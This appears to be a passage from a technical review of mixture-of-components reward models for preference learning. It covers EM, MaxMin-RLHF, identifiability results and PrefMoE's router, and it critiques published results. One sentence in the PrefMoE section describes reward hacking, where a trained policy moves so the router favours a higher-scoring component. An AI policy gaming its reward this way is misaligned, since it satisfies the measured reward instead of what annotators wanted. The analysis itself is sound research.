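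MoE-DPO had an easier division to learn, since its prompts came from either film or book reviews. Ordinary DPO scored 0.603 for sentiment on films and 0.648 on books. MoE-DPO scored 0.638 and 0.709 with a router that had been trained in advance to tell the two apart and did so about 65% of the time. Letting the router continue to learn raised the book score to 0.734 and left the film score almost unchanged. The prompts in this test contained evidence about which component to use, whereas a robot segment may contain no evidence about the person judging it.

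## Fitting a mixture with fixed weights

With fixed weights, each component produces a constant share of the labels. Researchers know neither the reward functions nor which component produced each label, so the standard fitting method alternates between estimating the two. If they knew the reward functions, they could work out which component probably produced each label. They could train each component as an ordinary reward model if they knew which labels it had produced.

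### Expectation-maximisation

The method is called expectation-maximisation, or EM. The probability that component $k$ gives to the answer the annotator chose is $p_k$. EM starts with components that differ and repeats three steps, which Mix-DPO adapts for policies.

1. Compute responsibilities. For each label, component $k$ gets the share
$$q_k = \frac{w_k\,p_k}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}.$$
2. Refit each component. Every component trains on all the labels, with each label's cross-entropy loss multiplied by the component's responsibility for it.
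3. Update the weights. The new $w_k$ is component $k$'s average responsibility over all the labels.

The same responsibilities scale the gradients under probability averaging, but EM holds them fixed during the refit. The components have to start out different because identical ones would get responsibilities equal to their weights, so they would train on the same labels in the same proportions and stay identical.

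Suppose four annotators compare segments A and B, and three of them prefer A. Two components start with equal weights. Component 1 scores A one point above B, and component 2 scores it one point below.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score difference | +1 | −1 |
| Responsibility for each label preferring A | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Responsibility for the label preferring B | 0.27 | 0.73 |
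| Weighted labels for A | 2.19 | 0.81 |
| Weighted labels for B | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| New score difference | +2.10 | +0.10 |
| New weight | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Each new score difference is the log-odds of the component's weighted labels, so component 1 gets $\ln(2.19/0.27) = 2.10$. The mixture now predicts that 75% of annotators will prefer A, which is the observed share. The average loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.562, the lowest possible for these labels when the model isn't given the annotators' identities. A second iteration changes nothing.

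Starting from differences of $+2$ and $-2$ also gives a perfect fit after one iteration, but with a different solution. The new differences are 3.10 and $-0.90$, with weights of 0.69 and 0.31. Both groups lean towards A in the earlier solution, but they disagree in this one. More labels on this pair cannot show which solution is right, because the mixture has three numbers to set and only one observed share to fit.

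Hard assignment, a cruder version of EM, gives each label entirely to the component with the highest responsibility for it. In the example, component 1 would get the three labels for A and component 2 the one label for B. Each component's labels would then be unanimous, so fitting would push its score difference towards infinity. The fitted model would show a sharp split between two groups, even though the four labels are weak evidence of any split.

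The refit itself depends on what is being compared. For a fixed list of items, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe a method by Gormley and Murphy from 2008. If $\gamma_i = e^{R(i)}$ is the strength of item $i$ in one component, the method applied to pairs repeats the update

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{sum of } q \text{ over the comparisons that } i \text{ won}}{\text{sum of } q/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j) \text{ over all comparisons of } i \text{ with any } j}.$$

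Without the responsibilities, this is the rule that Ernst Zermelo used in 1929. Robot trajectories rarely recur in a dataset, so a component has to be a function of the trajectory's features or a neural network, and refitting it means running gradient descent for a while.

An exact iteration of EM never lowers the likelihood, but EM can converge to a local maximum. The usual precaution is to run it from several starting points and keep the best result. Fang and colleagues describe the methods for mixtures as mostly empirical, and list efficient algorithms with proven convergence among the field's open problems. As an alternative to EM, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) fits two components to rankings by matching observed frequencies to the model's. This method was much faster than Gormley and Murphy's and about as accurate for the same amount of data.

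### MaxMin-RLHF

Hard assignment makes more sense when it sorts whole annotators instead of single labels. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses it this way for text responses. For each annotator, the method multiplies the probabilities that each component gives to that person's answers, then assigns the person to the component with the largest product. Each component then trains on its annotators' labels, and the two steps repeat.

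Knowing who gave each label makes it much easier to infer which component a person's labels came from. With the starting components in the example above, a single label for A is 2.7 times as likely under component 1 as under component 2. Three such labels from one person are 20 times as likely, which gives component 1 a responsibility of 95% for that person. Ten such labels make component 1 almost certain. But the method can't represent a person who switches between standards.

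Chakraborty and colleagues tested the sorting with annotators simulated by GPT-4, which they prompted to follow different preferences. They mixed 60 training annotators from two equal groups and fitted two reward models. By the fourth iteration every annotator was in the right group, and the results were similar on three datasets. Real people would probably be harder to sort, since the simulated annotators followed written standards and the researchers knew there were two groups.

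The "MaxMin" in the name refers to what happens next. The policy is trained to maximise the expected reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward fitted for group $u$, and the last term penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model. Each round of training finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the policy for that group. Chakraborty and colleagues take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. *MPO* (2025) relates the max-min objective to the weighted sum of rewards, since choosing the weights that minimise the weighted objective leads to the max-min objective.

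This objective doesn't use the mixing weights, so a group's size doesn't affect its influence on the policy. In the banana household, the first person scores the middle shelf 3, the top 2 and the bottom 0, while the second scores the middle 0, the top 2 and the bottom 3. If we ignore the penalty term, the max-min choice is the top shelf, which gives both people 2. Alternating between the other two shelves would give each person an average of 1.5.

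That answer depends on the zero points of the two people's scores, which preference labels can't determine. Adding 5 to all of the second person's scores changes none of that person's preferences, but the first person then has the lower score wherever the banana goes. The max-min choice becomes the middle shelf, which the second person likes least. Measuring each group's gain over the starting policy would remove the arbitrary constants but would not put the two groups' rewards on a common scale.

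In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews from labels in which 80% favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured brevity. The reviews were positive but long with a single reward model, and positive and short with the max-min objective. These two aims are compatible, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when serving one group means disappointing the other.

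A second set of experiments used Tulu2-7B, a larger language model. A single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group of annotators' labels fell from 70.4% when the training data had equal groups to 48.8% at a ratio of two to one and 42.0%, worse than guessing, at ten to one. Overall accuracy, which weights the two groups equally, fell from 68.6% to 56.8%. Weighting the groups by their shares of the training data instead gives 68.9% at ten to one, about the same as with equal groups, so that average hardly shows the harm to the smaller group.

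The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained policy won against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge. Each dataset has two groups, A and B, and B is the minority in the last row.

| Training | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
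| One reward, ten to one | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The sorting experiment had equal groups, so the middle row is the closest comparison for the max-min policy. The policy leads there by 1 to 3 points in five columns and by 8 points in the sixth. The test used only 50 prompts, and with 50 comparisons a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. All six differences favour MaxMin-RLHF, which is mildly encouraging, but the results show more clearly that a single reward serves a small minority badly.

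Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on pooled labels must do worse for a minority group than the best policy for that group. The lower bound on this gap grows as the group shrinks. They present this as an impossibility result for single-reward training. A max-min policy has a related limit, because a single policy can't be the best one for two groups that want opposite things.

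### What pairwise labels can identify

MaxMin-RLHF requires knowing who gave each label. Many datasets don't record this, and without it, even unlimited pairwise labels may not be enough to reveal the components.

Renumbering the components or adding a constant to all of one component's scores leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so these ambiguities are harmless. Apart from them, a mixture model is strictly identifiable if different parameters always give different label probabilities. It is generically identifiable if this can fail only for a set of parameters with measure zero. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have no chance of landing in such a set, just as a random point in a square has no chance of being exactly on the diagonal.

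*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to strict identifiability for pairwise labels. In the version here, two populations, each made up of two groups of equal size, score five trajectories.

| Population | Group | A | B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes or dislikes A and B together | First half | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| | Second half | −2 | −2 | 0 |
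| Splits over A and B | First half | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| | Second half | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In both populations, the second half's scores are the negatives of the first half's. If one half prefers a trajectory with probability $g(d)$, the other prefers it with probability $g(-d) = 1 - g(d)$, so every pair splits 50:50 overall. The same would happen with any reward function and its negative, or with people who have no preference.

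However, Zhang and colleagues prove that such cases are exceptional. Two Bradley-Terry components are generically identifiable from pairwise labels if there are at least five items and the exact share is known for every pair. Five is a natural threshold because with fewer items there are more unknowns than observed shares. With $n$ items, each component has $n-1$ free scores and the mixture has one free weight, so there are $2n-1$ unknowns and $n(n-1)/2$ observed shares. Four items give six shares for seven unknowns, and five give ten shares for nine.

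Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite the equations as polynomials and use algebra software to check one numerical case with five items. Its only two solutions are the true mixture and the same mixture with its components swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends this result to almost all other cases. For each additional item, the remaining equations are linear and almost always have one solution.

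Strict identifiability fails because pairwise comparisons don't identify the components of some mixtures. But with two components and at least five items, almost every mixture is identifiable in principle. Myers and colleagues therefore went too far when they wrote in 2021, a year before this proof, that the exceptions prevent methods based on pairwise comparisons from being extended to mixtures.

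Their caution was reasonable in practice. The exceptional cases include evenly divided populations with opposite preferences, which are among the cases where a mixture seems most useful. Mixtures close to an exception are also hard to recover. If the groups in the table make up 51% and 49% of each population instead of equal halves, the two populations' shares differ by at most 1.5 percentage points on any pair. Detecting a difference that small takes several thousand labels on a single pair, but most tasks in the Uni-RLHF collection have only 2,000 labelled pairs in total. When the pairs come from long recordings, few segments are likely to appear more than once, so learning about the components from the labels depends on the reward model generalising correctly between similar segments. The 2022 proof gives no guarantee for three or more components.

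### Rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

Anonymous pairwise labels don't show how one person's answers are related. Someone who prefers A to C probably also prefers B to C if people in the population tend to like or dislike A and B together, but probably prefers C to B if people who like one tend to dislike the other. A ranking of three or more trajectories captures this relationship because all of its comparisons come from one person at one time.

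The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. The probability of ranking $K$ trajectories in the order $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_K$ is

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R(\xi_j)}}.$$

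With two trajectories this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The first member of the banana household picks the middle shelf first with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^2+1) = 0.71$, and then picks the top over the bottom with probability 0.88. The probability of ranking the shelves middle, top, bottom is the product, 0.62. The second member would give that ranking less than 1% of the time. In a mixture, the probability of a ranking is the weighted average of the components' probabilities, and EM works as before, with one responsibility for each ranking.

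Rankings can separate the two populations that pairwise labels couldn't. Under the Plackett-Luce model, 77% of people in the population that splits over A and B rank C between them, but only 15% do in the population that likes or dislikes A and B together. A dozen or so rankings would usually be enough to tell which population gave them.

Zhao, Piech and Xia worked out how many items people have to rank for the components to be identifiable. A mixture of $M$ components is not strictly identifiable from rankings of $2M-1$ or fewer items. For two components this limit is exact, so three items are too few and four are enough. They also prove that a mixture is generically identifiable from rankings of $K$ items, with $K$ at least 6, if

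$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of 6 items are therefore enough for 2 components, since $\lfloor 4/2 \rfloor! = 2$, and rankings of 8 are enough for 6, since $\lfloor 6/2 \rfloor! = 6$. With 7 items, the guarantee still covers only 2 components. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the case of two components and four items shows. It also guarantees only generic identifiability. Using 6 components with 8 items exceeds the limit for strict identifiability, so some exceptional mixtures cannot be recovered.

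People don't have to give complete rankings. For two components and four or more items, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that any of several simpler kinds of answer is enough: each person's top three in order, their top two plus pairwise comparisons, or their favourite from each set of two, three or four items. Naming the best of four clips is much easier than giving a full ranking.

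### Learning two rewards for one robot

Myers and colleagues applied this theory to robots. Each of their components is a linear reward function, $R_m(\xi) = \omega_m \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ is a list of features of the trajectory and $\omega_m$ is a list of numbers that set how much each feature counts. In a simulated moon landing, the eight features include path length, final speed and distance from the landing pad. For the banana task, 13 features describe the shelf, the speed, the grip, the position on the shelf and whether anything fell off.

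The theory covers rankings of a complete list of items, but a robot has hundreds of trajectories and people can rank only a few at a time. Myers and colleagues show that the same condition holds for queries of $K$ trajectories drawn from a larger set. If two different mixtures predicted the same answers to every possible query, some query would still contain trajectories on which the mixtures differ, which would contradict the original theorem.

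Myers and colleagues estimate a posterior, a probability distribution over all the reward functions and weights given the rankings so far, rather than the single best fit that EM would return. They start from a normal distribution for each $\omega_m$ and a uniform one for the weights, and multiply by the mixture's probability for each observed ranking. The result has no simple formula, so they draw samples from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. This algorithm proposes a small random change to the parameters and accepts it if the posterior probability rises. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old one.

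A single long run of the algorithm tends to get stuck around one peak of the posterior, so the method uses 100 separate runs of 200 steps and keeps only the last point of each. Some peaks are the same mixture with its components renumbered, so averaging over all the samples would blend different components together. To get a single estimate, it is better to take the most likely parameters or match up the components before averaging.

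The posterior makes it possible to choose useful questions. The method looks for the query $Q$ whose answer $x$ is expected to reveal the most about the parameters $\theta$, which is the one with the highest information gain:

$$I(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,x}\Big[\log P(x \mid Q, \theta) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta'} P(x \mid Q, \theta')\Big].$$

The gain is high when each plausible mixture makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ. Suppose two mixtures are equally plausible and the query is a pair of trajectories. If both mixtures predict an even split, the answer provides no information and the gain is zero. If one predicts a 90% chance that the first trajectory is preferred and the other predicts 10%, the gain is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. A query of six trajectories has 720 possible rankings, so the method estimates the gain from the 100 samples and searches for a good query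 by swapping one trajectory at a time. It picks each query without planning ahead because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable. Myers and colleagues note that this approach can be far from optimal in contrived cases.

### Simulations and user studies

The main simulations used two components and 15 queries, each answered with a ranking of six trajectories. With randomly chosen queries and 100 simulated pairs of people, the mixture's error in estimating the two reward functions fell as the number of rankings grew. The median error of a single reward model stayed roughly flat, and its mean error rose. The mixture was bound to have the lower error in the long run, because the error measure adds up the distances from both true reward functions and a single estimate can't match both.

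The comparison between query methods is more informative. With 75 simulated pairs of people, choosing queries by information gain cut the number needed in the moon landing task by about 35% compared with random queries and about 60% compared with volume removal, an older method that often asks about nearly identical trajectories, which people can't rank reliably. On the banana task, the reduction was about 25% compared with both. Myers and colleagues measured success in these comparisons by how well the mixture predicted new rankings. Information gain did not significantly reduce the error in the reward functions themselves on the banana task.

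They also trained policies for the moon lander on 150 of the learned reward functions and scored the policies on the true ones. Policies trained on rewards learned from information-gain queries scored higher on average, although results varied widely between reward functions.

In the first user study, 24 people ranked moon landings. Before each query, they received an instruction to favour either soft landings (with probability 0.6) or staying in the air as long as possible (with probability 0.4). The learning method didn't have access to the instruction. Each person answered 15 queries chosen by information gain, 15 random ones and 10 more for testing. With information gain, 9 or 10 queries were enough to match the final result of the 15 random ones, about 35% fewer.

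The second study used videos of a real Fetch robot placing the banana. The 26 participants worked in 13 pairs, and the researchers randomly chose which member answered each query, again with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. They told participants that no shelf was the correct one. Information gain sped up learning in the early rounds, but the two methods were close by the end. The saving was only about 10%, which Myers and colleagues attribute to an easier task with fewer differences between trajectories.

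Both studies support asking better questions, but they are weaker evidence that modeling people's preferences requires a mixture. In the moon landing study, the two standards came from the instructions, not from disagreement between people. The banana study let people choose, but the mixture's advantage over a single-reward baseline was not statistically significant. The average log-likelihood of a test ranking was $-4.70$ for the mixture and $-5.21$ for the baseline ($p = 0.11$).

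The baseline was also weak. It used only the top trajectory in each ranking and kept the size of the reward fixed. On the moon landings it scored $-8.23$, worse than the $-6.58$ from guessing all 720 orders with equal probability. The mixture scored $-5.91$, so it gave the observed rankings about twice the probability that guessing would. A single Plackett-Luce reward fitted to the full rankings would have been a fairer baseline in both studies.

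### Choosing the number of components

All these methods need the number of components in advance. MaxMin-RLHF's experiments used two components because the researchers had created two groups. With real annotators, the number is unknown, and Myers and colleagues suggest fitting mixtures of several sizes and comparing them.

The researchers tested what happens when the number of components is wrong. They simulated a population with five reward functions over three features, in which people ranked six trajectories at a time, and fitted mixtures with one, three, five and seven components. Five and seven components predicted new rankings best, so using too many did little harm. Three did much better than one, and only the single-component model was significantly worse than the best.

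The test went beyond what the theory guarantees, since rankings of six are known to suffice only for two components. In a separate set of 250 simulations with five reward functions, Myers and colleagues' method still clearly outperformed the alternatives. One likely reason is that the theory allows every trajectory its own score, while linear rewards are much more constrained. With three features, five linear components and their weights have only 19 free parameters, regardless of the number of trajectories, though neural network rewards would have many more.

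Held-out likelihood is a better guide than accuracy for comparing mixture sizes, because accuracy may stay the same even when a mixture fits the pooled probabilities better. With anonymous labels, even the likelihood may barely change, as in the earlier example where half the annotators were indifferent.

If the data record which annotator gave each label, a much more sensitive test is to hold out some annotators, compute responsibilities for each from part of their labels, and then predict the rest. A reasonable choice is the smallest number of components beyond which adding more doesn't clearly improve the predictions.

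Good predictions don't prove that the number of components is right. Splitting a component with a weight of 0.2 into two identical ones with weights of 0.1 each doesn't change any prediction. This is harmless if the mixture only has to predict labels. Adding a component that merely fits noise is riskier when the policy will serve the worst-off group, because the max-min objective treats a component with 1% of the weight the same as one with 60%.

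## Fitting a mixture whose weights depend on the trajectory

In a mixture with fixed weights, each component's influence is the same in every comparison. This fits poorly if people judge different kinds of behaviour by different standards. For example, a component that scores balance should perhaps count most when a robot is stumbling, and one that scores distance should perhaps count most when it is running well. PrefMoE, the mixture model for simulated robots by Yuan and colleagues, uses a router to set the weights separately for each segment.

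### How PrefMoE scores a segment

PrefMoE takes PrefMMT, the model with separate streams for states and actions, makes four copies of its last stage and adds a router. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the calculation has five steps:

1. Split the segment into a sequence of states and a sequence of actions, and run each through its own encoder. All four components share these two encoders.
2. Pool the encoders' outputs over time into one vector $c$, which summarises the whole segment.
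3. Pass $c$ to the router, a two-layer network that returns four weights $w_1(c), \dots, w_4(c)$.
4. Let each component relate the states to the actions by cross-attention. Each has its own parameters and produces its own reward $r_{k,t}$ for every step.
5. Blend the four rewards at each step and add up the results.

The last step gives the segment's score:

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k(c)\, r_{k,t}, \qquad R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k(c)\, R_k(\sigma).$$

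In the right-hand form, PrefMoE averages rewards, with separate weights for each segment. Suppose the model has two components and a segment has two steps. The first component gives the steps rewards of 0.4 and 0.1, the second gives them 0.2 and 0.5, and the router's weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The blended rewards are 0.35 and 0.20, which add up to a score of 0.55. The scores of the two segments in a pair then go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty that keeps the router from relying on one component.

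In PrefMoE, only the stage that joins states and actions has four versions. This makes sense if annotators notice mostly the same movements but differ in how they judge an action in its context, such as a hard push-off while the body leans forward. The shared encoders can learn patterns within the states or the actions alone, such as a rhythm or a sudden jerk, from everybody's labels. Sharing matters when a task has about 2,000 labelled pairs and a tenth of them go to validation. PrefMoE with one component is exactly PrefMMT, which makes PrefMMT a clean baseline.

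Training a policy requires a reward for every stored transition. PrefMoE follows the sliding-window rule that Zhao and colleagues used for PrefMMT. For each transition, the network reads the steps leading up to it and keeps only the last reward in its output.

The router receives a new window each time, so the weights can change during an episode. They also depend on different information than they did during fitting. In fitting, the pooled summary covers the whole training segment, so the weights for the tenth step depend on everything that happens later in the segment. In policy training, the window ends at the step being scored, so the router has no information about what follows. For a stumble that ends in a recovery, the router may therefore weight the reward models differently in fitting than in policy training.

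The changing weights also allow reward hacking. If one component consistently gives higher rewards than the others, a policy can increase its reward just by moving in ways that make the router give that component more weight.

### Keeping all four components in use

Without a penalty, PrefMoE's router collapsed onto a single component within the first 1,000 of 10,000 training epochs. Under reward averaging, each label affects a component in proportion to that component's weight. If one component has a weight of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the first gets 97 times as much training signal as each of the others. It improves faster, so training pushes the router to use it even more. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the same problem in large networks whose routers send each token to a few components, where rarely used components receive too little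 gradient to learn.

PrefMoE's load-balancing penalty is close to a common squared form. Write $\bar w_k$ for component $k$'s average weight over all the segments in a training batch, and $K$ for the number of components. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\bar w_k - \frac1K\Big)^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar w_k^2 - \frac1K.$$

*LoRA-Mixer* (2025), a paper on language models, proves that the sum of squares has only one minimum, where the average weights are equal. The paper leaves out the constant, which has no effect on training.

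With four components and an evenly routed batch, every $\bar w_k$ is 0.25 and the penalty is $4 \times 0.0625 - 0.25 = 0$. If the router sends the whole batch to one component, the penalty is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Yuan and colleagues multiply their penalty by 0.01, which would reduce the penalty for total collapse to 0.0075 in this form. Guessing at random on every pair gives a loss of 0.693, so a router that gained even a little accuracy by collapsing would still lower its total loss.

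The penalty also loses its grip as collapse proceeds. Suppose the weights come from a softmax and are the same for every segment. The slope of the penalty with respect to the router's raw score for the leading component is then

$$2\,w_1\Big(w_1 - \sum_j w_j^2\Big).$$

The penalty can keep a router from collapsing, but it can do little to reverse a collapse, because its slope shrinks as one weight approaches 1. The slope is 0.25 for weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.06 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and zero at complete collapse.

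Equal average weights don't guarantee that the components specialize. The penalty is zero if the router sends each quarter of the segments to a different component, but it is also zero if every segment gets weights of 0.25 for all four. In the second case the weights are fixed, so the mixture is equivalent to a single reward model. *Expert Race* (2025), which studies image generators, shows an intermediate case in which pairs of components follow the same selection rule, so four components act as two even though the load is perfectly balanced.

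A balancing penalty can work against specialisation. If one standard suited 90% of the segments and a second suited the rest, the best average weights would be 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the penalty would be 0.57. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) calls this conflict the specialization-balance dilemma. According to *Demons in the Detail* (2025), it is worse in language models that balance the load within small batches, because the router has to spread a batch across experts even when the whole batch comes from one subject. This affects PrefMoE less because it trains on one task at a time, and a batch of 256 pairs should be a fair sample of that task.

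PrefMoE also needs balance less than a language model does. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two purposes of the penalty, preventing collapse and spreading work evenly over the hardware. Only the first applies to PrefMoE, because it runs all four components on every segment. A penalty that acted only when a component's average weight fell below, say, 5% would prevent collapse without pushing the weights towards equality when some standards are more common than others. Another option is to weaken the penalty over time. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) cites an analysis by Mouzouni in which published language models balance their components early in training and later trade some balance for quality.

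### Policy scores against PrefMMT

Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE offline on six locomotion tasks, two mazes and five robot arm tasks from Meta-World. The locomotion and maze labels came from a pool of 100 crowdworkers, and the Meta-World labels came from 10 annotators. The researchers trained policies with Implicit Q-Learning, using five random seeds for every experiment. They judged the reward models by the resulting policies, not by held-out accuracy. The baselines were a Markovian model, PrefMMT and an offline version of RIME, which filters out suspicious labels.

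| Tasks | Markovian model | RIME, offline | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, normalised score | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze, normalised score | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Meta-World, success rate (%) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The locomotion average for PrefMoE is wrong. Its six scores are 83.7, 56.3, 108.4, 79.1, 87.6 and 85.8, which average 83.5, so its lead over PrefMMT in locomotion is 6.1 points, not 6.9. The other averages match the individual task scores.

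If the runs are independent, the reported spreads imply a standard error of about 1.0 for the locomotion lead, 1.3 for the maze lead and 0.8 for the Meta-World lead. The first two leads are much too large to be due to luck in training, but the Meta-World lead of 1.2 could easily be. These standard errors don't include variation from the choice of annotators or segment pairs.

PrefMoE beat PrefMMT on 11 of the 13 tasks. It lost on door-open (74.7% to 80.8%) and window-close (73.8% to 74.4%). The Markovian model beat both on window-close, with 75.4%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to a lack of disagreement. They argue that opening a door depends on one moment of contact that everyone judges alike, and that closing a window is a fixed routine. They don't support this with a measured rate of agreement.

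They also cite the large variation in scores on another arm task, sweep-into, as a sign that annotators disagreed about it. But for three of the four models, scores varied more on door-open, a task on which people supposedly agree. In any case, variation between training runs on the same labels measures how stable the training is, not how much people disagree.

The paper's text and table contradict each other about a maze called antmaze-medium-play. According to the text, PrefMMT narrowly wins there because the simple layout leaves little to disagree about, but the table gives PrefMoE 65.1 and PrefMMT 60.4. The text probably refers to an older number, since Zhao and colleagues reported 66.2 for PrefMMT on this maze in 2024, just above PrefMoE's score. The paper is therefore explaining a PrefMoE loss that does not appear in its table, which shows how easily the amount of disagreement can be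 used to explain either outcome.

Some of the Meta-World baselines also seem to come from the 2024 paper. Both papers test the Markovian model and PrefMMT on button-press, sweep-into and window-close, and all six averages agree to one decimal place. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely. The 2024 models learned from 100 labels per task, so if PrefMoE learned from different labels, the comparison on these tasks can't separate the effect of the model from that of the labels.

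### A stronger plain network

The Markovian baseline performs far worse than the same kind of model in the Uni-RLHF paper, which published the crowd's labels. In that paper, Yuan, Hao and colleagues also trained policies with Implicit Q-Learning, using an ensemble of three plain networks as the reward model. The table compares average scores on the locomotion and maze tasks that the two papers share.

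| Reward model | Six locomotion tasks | Two mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian model, PrefMoE paper | 60.7 | 25.6 |
| Plain networks, Uni-RLHF paper | 81.2 | 61.1 |
| PrefMMT, PrefMoE paper | 77.4 | 48.6 |
| PrefMoE | 83.5 | 55.0 |

The plain networks do better than PrefMoE in the mazes and come within about two points of it in locomotion. On one hopper dataset, the Markovian model in the PrefMoE paper scored 27.5 and the plain networks in the Uni-RLHF paper scored 87.1. Policy training or some other implementation detail can therefore matter more than the choice between one component and four. It remains unclear whether plain networks are better than PrefMoE, because the two groups used different code and the earlier group ran only three seeds.

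It also weakens one of the PrefMoE paper's arguments. Yuan and colleagues argue that a Markovian model can't do well in a maze because judging a step requires information about the path so far, which cleaner labels can't supply. But with crowd labels for the same mazes, the plain networks averaged 61.1 without that information.

### More components

Yuan and colleagues varied the number of components with everything else fixed. In locomotion, the average rose from 77.4 with one component to 81.6 with two and 84.3 with four. Using the corrected average for four components reduces the second increase from 2.7 points to 1.9. In the large maze, antmaze-large-play, the score rose from 36.8 with one component to 44.8 with four, and the policy also found the goal earlier in training.

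They interpret the jump from one to two as the discovery of a second kind of preference, and the smaller gain after that as finer specialisation. One would also expect diminishing returns from making a network bigger or averaging more copies of it.

### Added label errors

In another test, Yuan and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the locomotion labels, on top of any errors the crowd had already made. For every 10% of labels reversed, PrefMMT lost 6.8 points on average, PrefMoE lost 3.4 and RIME lost 2.5. With 30% reversed, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score, while PrefMMT kept 74% and fell below RIME, scoring 57.0 to RIME's 59.8.

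PrefMoE is impressively resistant to wrong labels, given that no part of it was designed to detect them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the router protects the specialised components by sending pairs with corrupted labels mostly to one general-purpose component.

The architecture makes the router unlikely to isolate wrong labels. Its only input is a summary of the segment, so it sets the same weights whether the label is right or wrong. Because the researchers reversed labels at random, a segment's features don't predict whether its label is wrong. The router could isolate wrong labels only by memorising individual training pairs, which wouldn't help on new segments. Training also pushes a component that predicted the correct answer toward the wrong label, because reward averaging gives every component the same error, scaled by its weight.

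A simpler possibility is that the same wrong labels cause somewhat different errors in the four components, and some of these errors cancel when the model averages the components' outputs. An ensemble of four PrefMMT models would have the same advantage. If it were as robust to wrong labels as PrefMoE, the router would contribute nothing to PrefMoE's robustness.

### More annotators

The test most directly relevant to disagreement drew the locomotion labels from pools of 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators, keeping the total number of pairs fixed. As the pool grew, PrefMoE's average hardly changed but PrefMMT's fell sharply, so the gap between them was negligible with 10 annotators and large with 100. Yuan and colleagues conclude that annotators in a larger pool apply more varied standards, which PrefMoE can divide among its components, while PrefMMT has to fit a compromise between them.

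The problem is that ten people chosen at random are nearly as diverse as a hundred. Suppose annotators differ in how much they value speed. If $V$ is the variance of that value among all 100, the expected variance within a random pool of $n$ of them is

$$\frac{100}{99}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}\,V.$$

This is $0.91V$ for a pool of ten and $0.97V$ for a pool of 25. Random errors don't become more common in a larger pool either, since the average annotator is just as careless.

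Rare standards are a partial exception. If 5 of the 100 annotators share an unusual standard, 58% of random pools of ten will contain none of them. But in a pool that includes one, that person supplies a tenth of the labels, whereas all five together supply a twentieth in the full pool. Averaged over random pools of ten, the standard has the same influence as in the full pool.

So the result needs a different, or at least more specific, explanation. Perhaps the ten annotators happened to be unusually alike or unusually careful. Repeating the test with several random pools of ten would show how much the result depends on who is in the pool. Comparing pools of equal size with high and low measured agreement would be better still.

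If 100 people had shared a task's 2,000 pairs equally, any ten of them would have labelled only 200. Using the same number of labelled pairs for every pool would then mean training all the models on about 200 pairs, a tenth of the full set.

The test rules out the possibility that PrefMoE's extra parameters help by the same amount whatever the labels. Something about the labels from larger pools hurts PrefMMT more than PrefMoE. It could be disagreement between people, or any other property that makes the labels harder for a small network to fit.

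### Specialisation or extra capacity

PrefMoE never receives the annotator's identity, during fitting or afterwards, so its router can vary the weights by trajectory but not by annotator. If two people label the same pair in opposite ways, it makes the same prediction for both. Because PrefMoE averages rewards, a sufficiently flexible single network could learn the same scores.

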